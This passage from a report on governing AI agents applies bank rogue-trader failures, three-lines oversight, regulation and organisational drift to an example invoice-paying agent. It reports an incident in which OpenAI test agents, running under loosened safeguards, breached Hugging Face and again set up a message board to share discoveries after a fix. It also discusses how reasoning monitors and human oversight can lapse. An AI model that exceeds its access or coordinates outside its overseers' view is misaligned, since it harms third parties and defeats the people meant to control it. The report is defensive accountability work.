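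The July 5 team presumably had good reasons to think it had fixed the problem. But it judged the repair by its own findings, while another team had some of the evidence, much as happened at Société Générale. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI also had safeguards that might have helped, but it had not applied them to these tests. Its customer products run with several protections, including automated reviews of what a model is about to do. The tests ran with fewer because they were meant to find out what the models could do. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many of its most important training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents.

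OpenAI estimates that its monitoring, as it stood in August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be somewhat optimistic, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and improved its monitors for the behavior it found. Monitoring can only catch such behavior when it is running, and OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

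Firms that deploy agents can easily leave the same gap when they test new versions. A builder testing a new version of the invoice agent may turn off the alerts because they are a nuisance, or raise the limits to see how the agent handles large invoices. If that version has a working login to the bank, it can lose as much money as the approved one. The monitor's list of agents should include every test version that can reach a real system, and the alerts and stop switch should cover them all. A test version that works on copies of old invoices and has no access to the bank needs less monitoring.

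### Fifty alerts a day

Suppose the invoice agent and its checks raise 50 alerts a day, and a proper investigation takes 20 minutes on average, including a phone call or a search for an outside record. That is nearly 17 hours of work a day. If each person can spend six hours a day on alerts, after meetings, meals and other duties, the firm needs 2.8 people, or about three after allowing for vacations and illness.

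Suppose the firm employs only one person to investigate alerts. In eight uninterrupted hours she can investigate 24 of the 50 alerts. The table shows what she and the firm can do about the other 26.

| Response | What follows |
|---|---|
| She takes alerts in the order they arrive | The backlog grows by 26 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 520, and a new alert waits about 22 working days |
| She divides her time equally among all 50 | Each gets under 10 minutes, which is rarely enough to reach anyone outside the firm |
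| She takes the 24 that look most serious | Nobody ever examines the other 26 |
| The firm slows the agent to 192 payments a day | She can keep up if alerts fall in proportion, but clerks must pay the other 208 invoices |

Under the first response, the agent makes another 8,800 payments while an alert waits 22 working days, and a fraudster who has got one false invoice through can send many more. If 3 of each day's 50 alerts concern wrong payments, one person who takes alerts in order will reach about 360 of the 750 such alerts raised in a year.

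The second is probably the most common, because it leaves no visible backlog. A monitor with under 10 minutes for an alert will tend to ask the owner and accept a plausible answer. Société Générale's staff worked under similar pressure. The volume of transactions in Kerviel's area had doubled in a year, and the middle office was short of people throughout 2007 after many had left. Davies reports that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which reviewed the bank's controls, also found that the resources for control did not match the level of trading. Nobody can know how many of the 39 alerts a larger staff would have pursued further, since the procedures did not require outside checks either, but a rule requiring a phone call helps little if staff have no time to make it.

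A firm that can't hire two more people may still be able to reduce the work. If the 50 alerts concern only 30 separate problems, listing them by problem cuts the work from nearly 17 hours to 10. If 10 of those problems arise because the agent misreads one supplier's invoice layout, correcting the agent's instructions leaves 20. Those take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which one monitor can manage on most days.

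Raising the threshold until only 24 alerts a day remain is much easier and may be sensible, but the firm should first test the new threshold on past wrong payments to see how many it would have missed. The monitor can propose the change, but the person who controls the agent's limits decides, as with the AI checker's threshold.

If the firm examines only the most serious alerts, the monitor should still spend an hour a day on three of the others, chosen at random. That leaves her time for 21 serious alerts a day. In a month of 20 working days, she will read about 60 alerts that the software ranked as minor. If several turn out to be wrong payments, the firm needs to change the ranking.

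The agent's limits should also tighten as the backlog of alerts grows. The payment system could halve the agent's daily limit when more than 48 alerts are waiting, or two days' work for one person, and stop the agent at 100. Since a backlog would then make the owner's invoices late, he has a reason to argue for more monitoring staff or fix whatever is causing the alerts.

A single monitor will also be ill or on vacation at times. Kerviel's desk had no direct manager for 11 weeks, during which he signed off his own results. If the monitor is away and has no deputy, the invoice agent should prepare its payments and hold them until she returns.

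## Assigning accountability and independent audit

Suppose the invoice agent pays a nonexistent supplier $4,900 a week for six months, and the firm loses $127,400. The builder points out that the agent followed its mandate. The person who approves large payments never saw these because each was under $5,000. The clerk who approved the supplier had called its phone number, and someone had picked up. The monitor received no alert because every payment matched a purchase order. All four may be right about their own work, but nobody is accountable for the loss.

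Dividing duties makes it more likely that nobody will accept responsibility when something goes wrong. This can happen even where duties are barely divided, as at Barings, where nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994. The remedy is to make one person, the agent's owner, responsible for the result, while others remain responsible for their own duties. When a false supplier is discovered, the owner has to explain the loss to the chief executive, find out which control failed and get it repaired, even if somebody else made the mistake.

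An owner can fairly be held accountable for an agent even though he can't change its limits, close its alerts or choose who monitors it. Those restrictions only stop him from loosening the controls on his own project. He can always ask for tighter controls, and he can give the agent less to do. If the firm won't pay for enough people to follow up alerts, for example, he can have the agent handle half as many invoices.

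Each agent should have one owner, even if several departments use it. If the owner leaves and nobody replaces them within a few days, the agent should stop running.

### The three lines

Banks and many other large organizations divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The business unit that takes a risk manages it. A separate risk function sets standards and challenges the business unit. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board of directors. The table applies this model to the invoice agent.

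| Line | Who | What they answer for | What they must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business | The head of accounts payable, who owns the agent, with its builder and the approver of large payments | The agent's results, including its losses | Approve the agent's deployment or close its alerts |
| The risk function | A risk manager, who approves deployment and controls the limits, and the monitor | Whether the controls are strong enough and someone follows up alerts | Build the agent, or earn a bonus that depends on its savings |
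| Internal audit | An auditor who reports to the board's audit committee | Whether the business and the risk function did their jobs | Approve anything that the auditor will later examine |

The administrator who holds the agent's credentials and the accountant who controls the ledger should also work outside accounts payable. Otherwise the owner, as their manager, could pressure them.

The risk manager needs the power to refuse deployment. If she can only advise, an owner with a deadline will go ahead despite her objections. One workable rule is that only the chief executive can overrule her, in writing, with a copy to the audit committee. She should have to give reasons for a refusal and state what would change her mind. Otherwise she has a motive to refuse too often, because people will blame her for a loss she allowed but rarely for savings she prevented. If the agent would save $300,000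 a year, each month of unnecessary delay costs $25,000.

The auditor works from samples. Suppose the monitor closes one alert in 20 without an outside check. An auditor who examines 25 closed alerts at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one of these, and examining 60 raises the chance to 95%. She should also repeat a few of the access tests herself.

Finding a fault achieves little if nobody fixes it. Barings' managers, for example, did not carry out their auditors' main recommendation. The audit committee can give the owner a reason to fix each fault by setting a deadline and having the agent stopped if the owner misses it.

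### What critics of the three lines say

The most damaging criticism of the three lines came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after the financial crisis and several scandals. In 2013 it concluded that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibility was blurred and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money.

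It is hard to give a risk manager standing just by changing the organization chart. JPMorgan's model reviewers had the formal power to reject a new risk model but approved it after a weak review. It helps if the risk manager earns about as much as the owner, has worked in the business, and can't be dismissed by anyone whose projects she reviews. A firm can also count how often she refuses approval. If she has approved 40 agents and changes in a row, either the owners are very careful or her review isn't an effective check.

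Critics also complain that owners push responsibility onto the risk function. Once the risk manager has approved an agent, its owner can blame her for later losses. She may take on this responsibility without noticing if she rewrites the owner's mandate until she can approve it, so she would do better to send it back with her objections. The firm should also charge the agent's losses to the owner's budget, whoever approved the agent, so that the owner remains responsible for them.

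Duplicated work is a milder problem, but it annoys people more. The tester may run 1,000 past invoices through a new version of the agent, then the risk manager asks for a similar test, and six months later the auditor asks for another. One test is enough if the risk manager and the auditor can trust it. The risk manager can choose some of the invoices and read the cases where the old and new versions disagree, and the auditor can rerun 50 of them to confirm that the tester reported the results correctly. This saves time but gives up some independence, because an error in the shared test set will mislead all three.

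The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised its version of the three lines in 2020. The revision lets managers combine the work of the business and the risk function in some cases but keeps internal audit independent of management. That flexibility suits a firm with 30 employees, where an outside accountant may be the only auditor. But if an agent can send out $400,000 a day without anyone's approval, someone outside its owner's department should have the power to refuse deployment.

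### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

The same commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame because nobody could show who had been responsible for what. Its proposals led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority enforce it. The regime would not cover the manufacturer with the invoice agent, but the same method would suit any firm.

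Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area her statement covers. She must also take reasonable steps to ensure her part of the business is controlled effectively. Regulators have to show what she should have done and didn't, so a breach alone doesn't make her liable.

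The regulators have declined to create a special post for AI, so in many firms attention will fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could avoid accountability by pointing to those two. If a bank uses an agent to settle customers' complaints, the manager in charge of complaints is accountable for the agent's results, even if she had no contact with the people who built it.

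It is not fully settled what steps would be reasonable for a manager to take. From past cases about computer systems, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard infers that a manager should consider what the tool is for, what it depends on, how staff tested and approved it, and how well it performs in use. In one such case, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure TSB's main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances without testing them runs a similar risk.

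Addleshaw Goddard also describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the time for a decision from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but the tool fails badly in the other 5%. The law firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable.

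Her defense would depend heavily on what she measured in the pilot. If 5% of decisions are bad, a pilot with 100 customers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one bad decision. She would probably have known about the problem if she had someone check the decisions for errors, but she might not have if she measured only speed. Her defense would also depend on how quickly she acted once customers began to complain.

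In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI, according to the law firm HFW. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on senior managers' accountability by the end of the year. Linklaters, another law firm, says that the industry has generally supported the UK's approach and that new standards would overlap with rules that are already very long.

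Guidance has been piecemeal. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, looked at AI in retail finance up to 2030 and beyond but changed no rules. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports the review's warning that opaque decisions could make it harder to identify the responsible individual and for managers to prove they had meaningful control. The review also expressed doubt that having a human in the process is a safeguard in itself, since human reviewers need the right information and the ability to question what the AI produces.

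In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November the FCA addressed AI agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior management remain accountable, including when another company supplies the technology.

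Regulators have not yet brought a case about an agent, but a sensible manager will prepare as if she had to defend herself in one. She will keep a list of the agents in her area, the test results she saw before approving each one, monthly figures on how customers fared, and a record of what she did when they got worse. Her statement of responsibilities should mention the agents, so that she and the chief operations officer don't each assume the other is watching them.

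### What other authorities ask for

The UK regime identifies who is accountable for an agent but doesn't by itself require different people to build, approve and monitor it. Other authorities also ask for human oversight more often than for dividing these tasks among different people, and many of their texts on agents aren't binding.

The clearest binding rule on separation is Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. It requires each firm to have procedures that prevent supervisors from supervising their own activities and from reporting to, or having their pay set by, people they supervise. A firm that is too small to comply must document why it can't and how it supervises instead. FINRA wrote the rule for people, but a head trader who configures a trading agent and also reviews its trades is arguably supervising his own activities.

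In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a consultation on proposed AI risk guidelines that cover agents. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would apply stronger controls where more is at stake, including more independent review before deployment. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

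The other is the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026 for organizations of every kind. It advises organizations to limit what an agent can access, allocate responsibilities among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and require a person's approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to check that human oversight keeps working. An organization could follow most of this advice and still let one engineer both build an agent and approve its payments.

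The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. They would not normally cover an agent that pays a manufacturer's invoices. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally forbids assigning oversight to the people who configured the system.

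Article 14 has only one four-eyes rule. If a system identifies someone remotely by biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A firm planning around these dates should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

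| Text | Binding? | Separate people | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes, for US brokers | Nobody supervises their own activities | Supervision of the firm's business in general |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | No | No | Firms should consider where to keep a human in the loop |
| Proposed MAS guidelines | No, but MAS weighs compliance | More independent review where risk is higher | In proportion to risk |
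| Singapore's agentic framework | No | Divides responsibilities, without a fixed list of duties to keep apart | Approval at important points |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | Two people confirm a remote biometric match | Built into the system's design |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | No | Trained people with authority to act |
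| UK senior managers regime | Yes, for financial firms | No, but one named manager answers for each area | Part of the manager's reasonable steps |

US banks have another gap, since the model risk guidance of April 2026 excludes agents. A firm that does only what these texts require for agents may therefore have a trained person watching each agent without making that person independent of whoever built it. The general rules on segregating duties still apply and are the better starting point.

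### The AI developers' own teams and auditors

The companies that build the most capable models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they develop, test and deploy their systems themselves. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. These layers resemble the three lines with an outside auditor added.

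The companies have since agreed that each will form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls in place and will aim to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee that meets in January may therefore have little from the auditor to review, because the auditor will have had about a month and the standards may be only days old.

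The accord also doesn't establish who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

An auditor's independence depends more on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them than on how the contract describes them. A US law passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, requires a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to appoint, pay and oversee the outside financial auditor. It also bars the auditor from designing the company's financial information systems. The arrangement isn't perfect, because the company still provides the money, but the executives being audited no longer choose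 the auditor. An AI company could adopt a similar arrangement, in which a committee of independent directors hires the auditor for a fixed term of several years, approves the scope of the audit and publishes the reasons for any early dismissal.

Even a well-intentioned evaluator can be influenced by its reliance on developers for access. In its investigation of OpenAI, the nonprofit METR examined the Hugging Face incident and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. To its credit, METR also acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its main conclusions. An auditor with a fixed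 term and a guaranteed right of access would have less reason for that concern.

Internal safety teams are easier to influence, because the company employs them. The head of the team should report to the board committee, which should also set her pay and approve any dismissal. She should be able to stop a test or a release, and to refuse a restart. Singh recommends that OpenAI's safety team have this last power, and that the company record its evidence and reasons whenever it resumes work. The rest of the team needs protection too. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the researchers' colleagues may now think twice before raising an alarm. Having the board committee review such dismissals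 would reassure them somewhat.

### The argument over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues raise those dismissals as part of a larger complaint. After the Hugging Face incident, many people called OpenAI's agents "rogue" or "misaligned", meaning that the agents pursued something their developers didn't intend. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this description hides decisions by managers. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals, deliberately loosened the rules for some tests, advised in June that a test need not stop after an alert, and resumed testing in July. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held to account. They warn that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defense.

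There is a reasonable case against looking only at managers' decisions. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into another company, and the same loose rules might have done no harm with a less persistent model. Singh, who also dislikes the word "rogue", reports that after staff fixed the weakness, the agents again set up a message board and shared discoveries on it. An investigator who looks only at managers may miss that tendency, which the next firm will need to know about to choose its safeguards. OpenAI has also accepted some of the blame.

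Both sides can be right about the causes, because a model's behavior and a manager's decision can each be necessary for the same accident. They disagree about what to investigate first, and Nguyen and colleagues have the stronger case on that question. Staff can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behavior. A model's unpredictability also gives managers more reason to restrict it.

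A firm that blames its AI agent has not held anyone accountable. Freshfields notes that, according to the Law Commission, AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Banks went through a similar argument about blaming employees. French courts convicted Jérôme Kerviel, the "rogue trader" at Société Générale, but also held the bank accountable.

A firm can assign accountability internally through its incident report form. In the case of the false supplier, the owner would describe what the agent did and why it seems to have done it, then name who gave the agent the access it used, who saw a warning, and who decided to let it continue. If he fills in only the part about the agent, the audit committee should send the form back.

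## How separation erodes and how to detect it

A firm can separate duties well and later lose that separation without anyone deciding to end it. The Swiss bank UBS had line managers, three control functions and internal auditors, and it reviewed its defenses after Société Générale's loss in January 2008. In September 2011 the bank discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in London, had lost $2.3 billion.

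### Kweku Adoboli at UBS

Adoboli's desk at UBS traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and also bet with the bank's own money. In spring 2011 the bank limited the desk's net position to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli far exceeded these limits, mostly with stock index futures.

The Swiss regulator FINMA published its findings in *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), and Britain's then regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), published its own in a notice fining UBS £29.7 million. Adoboli recorded some real trades late. He also entered false futures trades against a counterparty called only "internal", which the software allowed without a named department or a matching entry. Other false trades had distant settlement dates and no outside party who could deny them. He smoothed his reported results with a hidden pool of profits that he called the "umbrella".

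A London court convicted him of two counts of fraud, acquitted him of four counts of false accounting and sentenced him to seven years in prison. The Financial Conduct Authority later banned John Hughes, the desk's most senior trader, from the industry, according to GlobalCapital's *Ex-UBS ETF trader banned for failings related to $2.3 billion losses*.

Supervision of the desk broke down when UBS moved the desk to a new division in April 2011. A supervisor in New York replaced the one who had sat near the traders in London, and nobody made specific arrangements for handing over the monitoring. A computer system produced reports of canceled, amended and late trades for supervisors to review, but the report on ETF trades kept going to the former supervisor. The report on futures did not work until August 26, and from then on it went only to the traders. FINMA adds that another important control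 report did not appear for several months and that nobody noticed.

The desk's revenue should also have raised questions. It was $9 million in all of 2010 and $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, about 23 times the 2010 quarterly average. Managers expected some increase because the desk's limits had gone up, but they did not ask why revenue rose several times as much as the limits.

Between June 23 and July 15, the desk broke its limits four times. On one occasion, Adoboli told his manager he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. The manager congratulated him, then reminded him that he needed permission. In two of the four cases, nobody took any specific action. UBS had also given Adoboli raises, bonuses and a place in a management program, although he had repeatedly broken its compliance rules.

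The operations division was supposed to ensure that trading records were complete and accurate. According to the FSA, operations staff saw their role as helping traders clear "breaks", the bank's term for records that do not match. They relied on traders' explanations and rarely questioned them. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which may have made them less willing to object. Junior staff had come to expect many breaks from the ETF desk, so another one did not seem worth reporting.

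The finance division did little better. In August, Adoboli asked it to exclude a total of $1.6 billion of profits and losses from the desk's results, mostly on the grounds that they were booking errors, and a junior controller agreed. On August 24, a committee discussed an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the difference a week later, and UBS discovered the fraud two weeks after that.

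### Repairs that nobody tested

UBS's July 2008 review found weaknesses that later mattered: reports on canceled and amended trades did not reveal unusual patterns, supervisors lacked useful information, and control staff did not challenge traders enough. The reviewers also suggested reviewing the ETF business separately because it was complex. But they found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically for a long time. Adoboli's concealment began that December, on a much smaller scale.

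A second review in December 2010 treated these problems as largely solved. UBS had installed the new reporting system and addressed the lack of challenge with "communication and training". It dropped the separate ETF review because an audit had recently covered the desk.

Internal auditors found in June 2010 that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated this a medium risk, so it did not go to the board's committees, and the auditors could close the finding by reviewing documents, without testing the fix. In July 2011 they raised a more serious problem with the same system and set a deadline of December 31, but the loss was discovered in September.

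The second review gave UBS credit for installing a repair. An auditor could have learned more by canceling a harmless futures trade and asking the New York supervisor the next day whether he had received a report. A firm with an invoice agent can run a similar test by triggering a false alert each month and timing the monitor's response.

### How a separation wears away

Exceptions often begin with whoever makes or saves the most money. At UBS, a manager congratulated a trader for a profit made by breaking the rules. At Allfirst, John Rusnak's supervisor often defended him when back-office and risk staff asked questions, according to The Irish Times' *Lack of controls gave Rusnak free rein*. An invoice agent that saves $300,000 a year has similar protection. Suppose its owner gets the approval threshold raised from $5,000 to $10,000 to clear a backlog in December. Nothing goes wrong, and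 nobody lowers the threshold in January. Such an exception needs an expiry date, as an emergency change does.

Volume can outgrow the control staff even if nobody changes a rule. The FSA said that UBS had failed to increase its controls along with the desk's revenue, according to International Business Times' *FSA Imposes £29.7m Fine on UBS over Adoboli Rogue Trading Scandal*. Agents' work can grow faster than a trading desk's because running another copy costs little. If the invoice agent's volume grows by 6% a month, it doubles in a year. The approver then has 80 large payments to read each day, with 6 minutes for each instead of 12. The mandate should cap the number of payments per approver, so that the firm has to hire someone or slow the agent when volume reaches the cap.

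UBS's operations staff depended on the trader for explanations, and a conscientious monitor can slip into the same habit. Suppose she investigates 50 alerts by asking the agent's owner for an explanation and then calling the supplier to check it, and the owner is right every time. By the 51st alert, the call seems like a waste of time, so she skips it. The owner may well be honest and right again, but she would not notice if he were wrong.

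Vacancies and reorganizations leave a control with nobody to operate it. Examples include Société Générale's desk without a manager and UBS's move to New York. At Allfirst, the supervisor apparently did not watch Rusnak's trading more closely after the trading manager between them left. If a firm merges accounts payable with purchasing, the agent's alerts may keep going to a mailbox that nobody reads while the agent keeps making payments. The firm should stop the agent during a handover until the new monitor has answered a test alert.

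People also keep old access when they change jobs. At UBS, a supervisor only kept receiving reports, but old access is more dangerous when it lets someone act. Suppose the engineer who built the invoice agent becomes an approver in the finance department, and nobody removes her right to edit the agent's instructions. She now holds two duties the firm meant to keep apart. An administrator should remove the old access before granting the new.

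A firm may automate both sides of a check one step at a time. In January, its agent prepares payments and a clerk matches them with purchase orders. In March, an AI checker takes over the matching, and by June another agent does the reconciliation. In September, an engineer puts the instructions for all three in one file to make them easier to maintain. Each step may have saved money and passed its own test, but one person can now change the payment, the check and the reconciliation. Allfirst had a smaller version of this problem when it automated the collection of exchange rates through Rusnak's computer.

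One such step came in August 2026, when Anthropic made Claude Code's automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. The check blocks many more dangerous commands than people do, so this was probably an improvement. But users who stop looking will not notice if the check gets worse. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at Garner Health says of its employees, "They don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore." His praise may be deserved, but somebody still has to monitor the check.

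Finally, reviewers can lose the skill to judge the work. FINMA found that UBS's control staff understood too little about the trades to challenge the desk. An agent can create the same ignorance in people who used to be experts. A clerk who matches 60 invoices a day knows which supplier's freight charges vary and which one never charges freight. After two years of approving an agent's work, she may have forgotten this, and her successor will never have learned it. The firm can slow this loss by having each reviewer process ten invoices a week without seeing the agent's work, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes per invoice.

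### Drift and the normalization of deviance

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why many reasonable decisions tend to move an organization in the same dangerous direction. Rasmussen pictures work in a space with three boundaries. The organization goes broke beyond the first, its staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People continually try small variations in how they work and tend to keep the ones that take less effort, while managers encourage the ones that cost less. Both pressures push the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

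Several layers of protection make the drift harder to see, because relaxing one layer usually has no immediate effect. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of wrong payments, and their misses are independent. Of the invoice agent's 1,000 wrong payments a year, one gets past all three. If each control relaxes until it misses 30%, which may be hard to notice in any one person's work, 27 get through.

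Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people, each trying to keep costs down, had made decisions about its load, passenger numbers, schedule and docking, and none of them could see how those decisions combined. He argues that once decisions like these have set up an accident, removing one trigger mostly means that another will set it off later.

He doubts that simply widening the safety margin will work, because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns help only while they continue. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it. For the invoice agent, the approver's screen could show how many minutes she has left for each waiting payment, and how many errors she and her colleagues caught in past tests at that speed.

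In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan focuses more on how people interpret warnings. She studied the loss of two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. NASA had known for years about the problem behind each accident. Hot gas had damaged the boosters' rubber seals on flights before the Challenger accident, and foam had often broken off the fuel tank before a piece fatally damaged Columbia. Each time, engineers examined the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and NASA kept flying. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, because a departure from what the design allowed gradually became normal.

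She found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedure for making decisions, though she had expected to find managers who broke the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Following the procedure added to NASA's confidence. The warnings were also hard to interpret. When flights with little or no damage followed a flight with damage, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so odd that nobody expected them to happen again. Others happened so often that they looked like normal operation, which is how UBS's junior staff came to see breaks from the ETF desk.

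The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger were also weak evidence of safety. If every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. An owner who cites his agent's 24 weeks without a fraud is relying on the same kind of evidence.

NASA had people whose job was to object, but they depended on the people they checked. Senior reviewers relied on the project's engineers for data and analysis. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organization they oversaw and could not run their own tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff did not speak up about the foam before Columbia's last flight, and so could not provide "checks and balances". NASA had hired more safety staff after Challenger, but when budgets fell it cut them again and gave more of the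 work to contractors. Its long run of safe flights made the cuts easier to justify.

Rasmussen's account predicts that controls will weaken first where they take the most time and where another control seems to cover the same risk. Vaughan's predicts that the people closest to the agent will be poor judges of how much the controls have weakened. Both suggest setting the alarm level in advance. If the mandate stops the agent at eight duplicate payments in a day, someone has to argue openly for raising the limit to ten. Without a set limit, people will see little difference between nine duplicates today and seven yesterday.

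These accounts come largely from disasters, so they tend to miss the many organizations that relax a useless rule without harm. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces in simulation the drift that Rasmussen describes, but this shows only that his assumptions lead to his conclusion. Vaughan herself warns that hindsight hides the accidents that NASA's reforms prevented. A relaxed control therefore needs investigating before anyone calls it erosion. The largest study of how people supervise agents shows how hard it can be to tell whether a control has eroded.

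### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops.

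The first result, that people approve individual steps less often as they get used to the agent, could be a sign of erosion and is what Rasmussen would predict. Anthropic interprets it differently, as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

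The rise in interruptions counts against the simplest account of erosion, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But not all interruptions are oversight. Users gave missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns, which is more than the 1.6% for new users but still a small share.

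Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and may approve less because the product originally required approval and they have since changed the setting. The data also compare groups of users, so the people who gave up approvals may not be the same people who interrupt more. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so some may have trusted it from the start.

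The study did not measure how many serious mistakes each kind of supervision catches in time, which is the decisive question. A fair test would plant the same mistakes in sessions where people approve each step and sessions where they only watch, then compare how many they stop before any harm occurs. If watchers stopped at least as many, the change from approving to watching would be sensible. In Anthropic's later experiment, testers who approved each step caught so few dangerous commands that watchers could match them without doing very well.

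For programming, the sensible reading therefore seems more likely, though it is unproven. Programmers can test code before they release it and can usually undo a change afterwards. An invoice agent's payment goes out in a second, so someone who notices it on a screen is too late to stop it. Watching the agent would be much more useful if the firm held payments until 4 p.m.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These questions are useful, but the firm should not count them as independent supervision, because the agent decides when a person looks at its work.

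### What to measure

A firm can watch for erosion with a few figures from its own systems. Someone outside accounts payable, such as the auditor, should calculate them every month and compare them with those from the first months after deployment.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A sign of erosion | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | The median time from opening a large payment to deciding on it | It falls from 12 minutes to 3 | A better screen has replaced slow searches |
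| Refusal rate | The share of requests that the approver rejects or sends back | It falls while the monitor finds more wrong payments | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Open exceptions | The number of raised limits, standing approvals and extra permissions in force, and the age of the oldest | Both rise month after month | The business has changed and the mandate needs rewriting |
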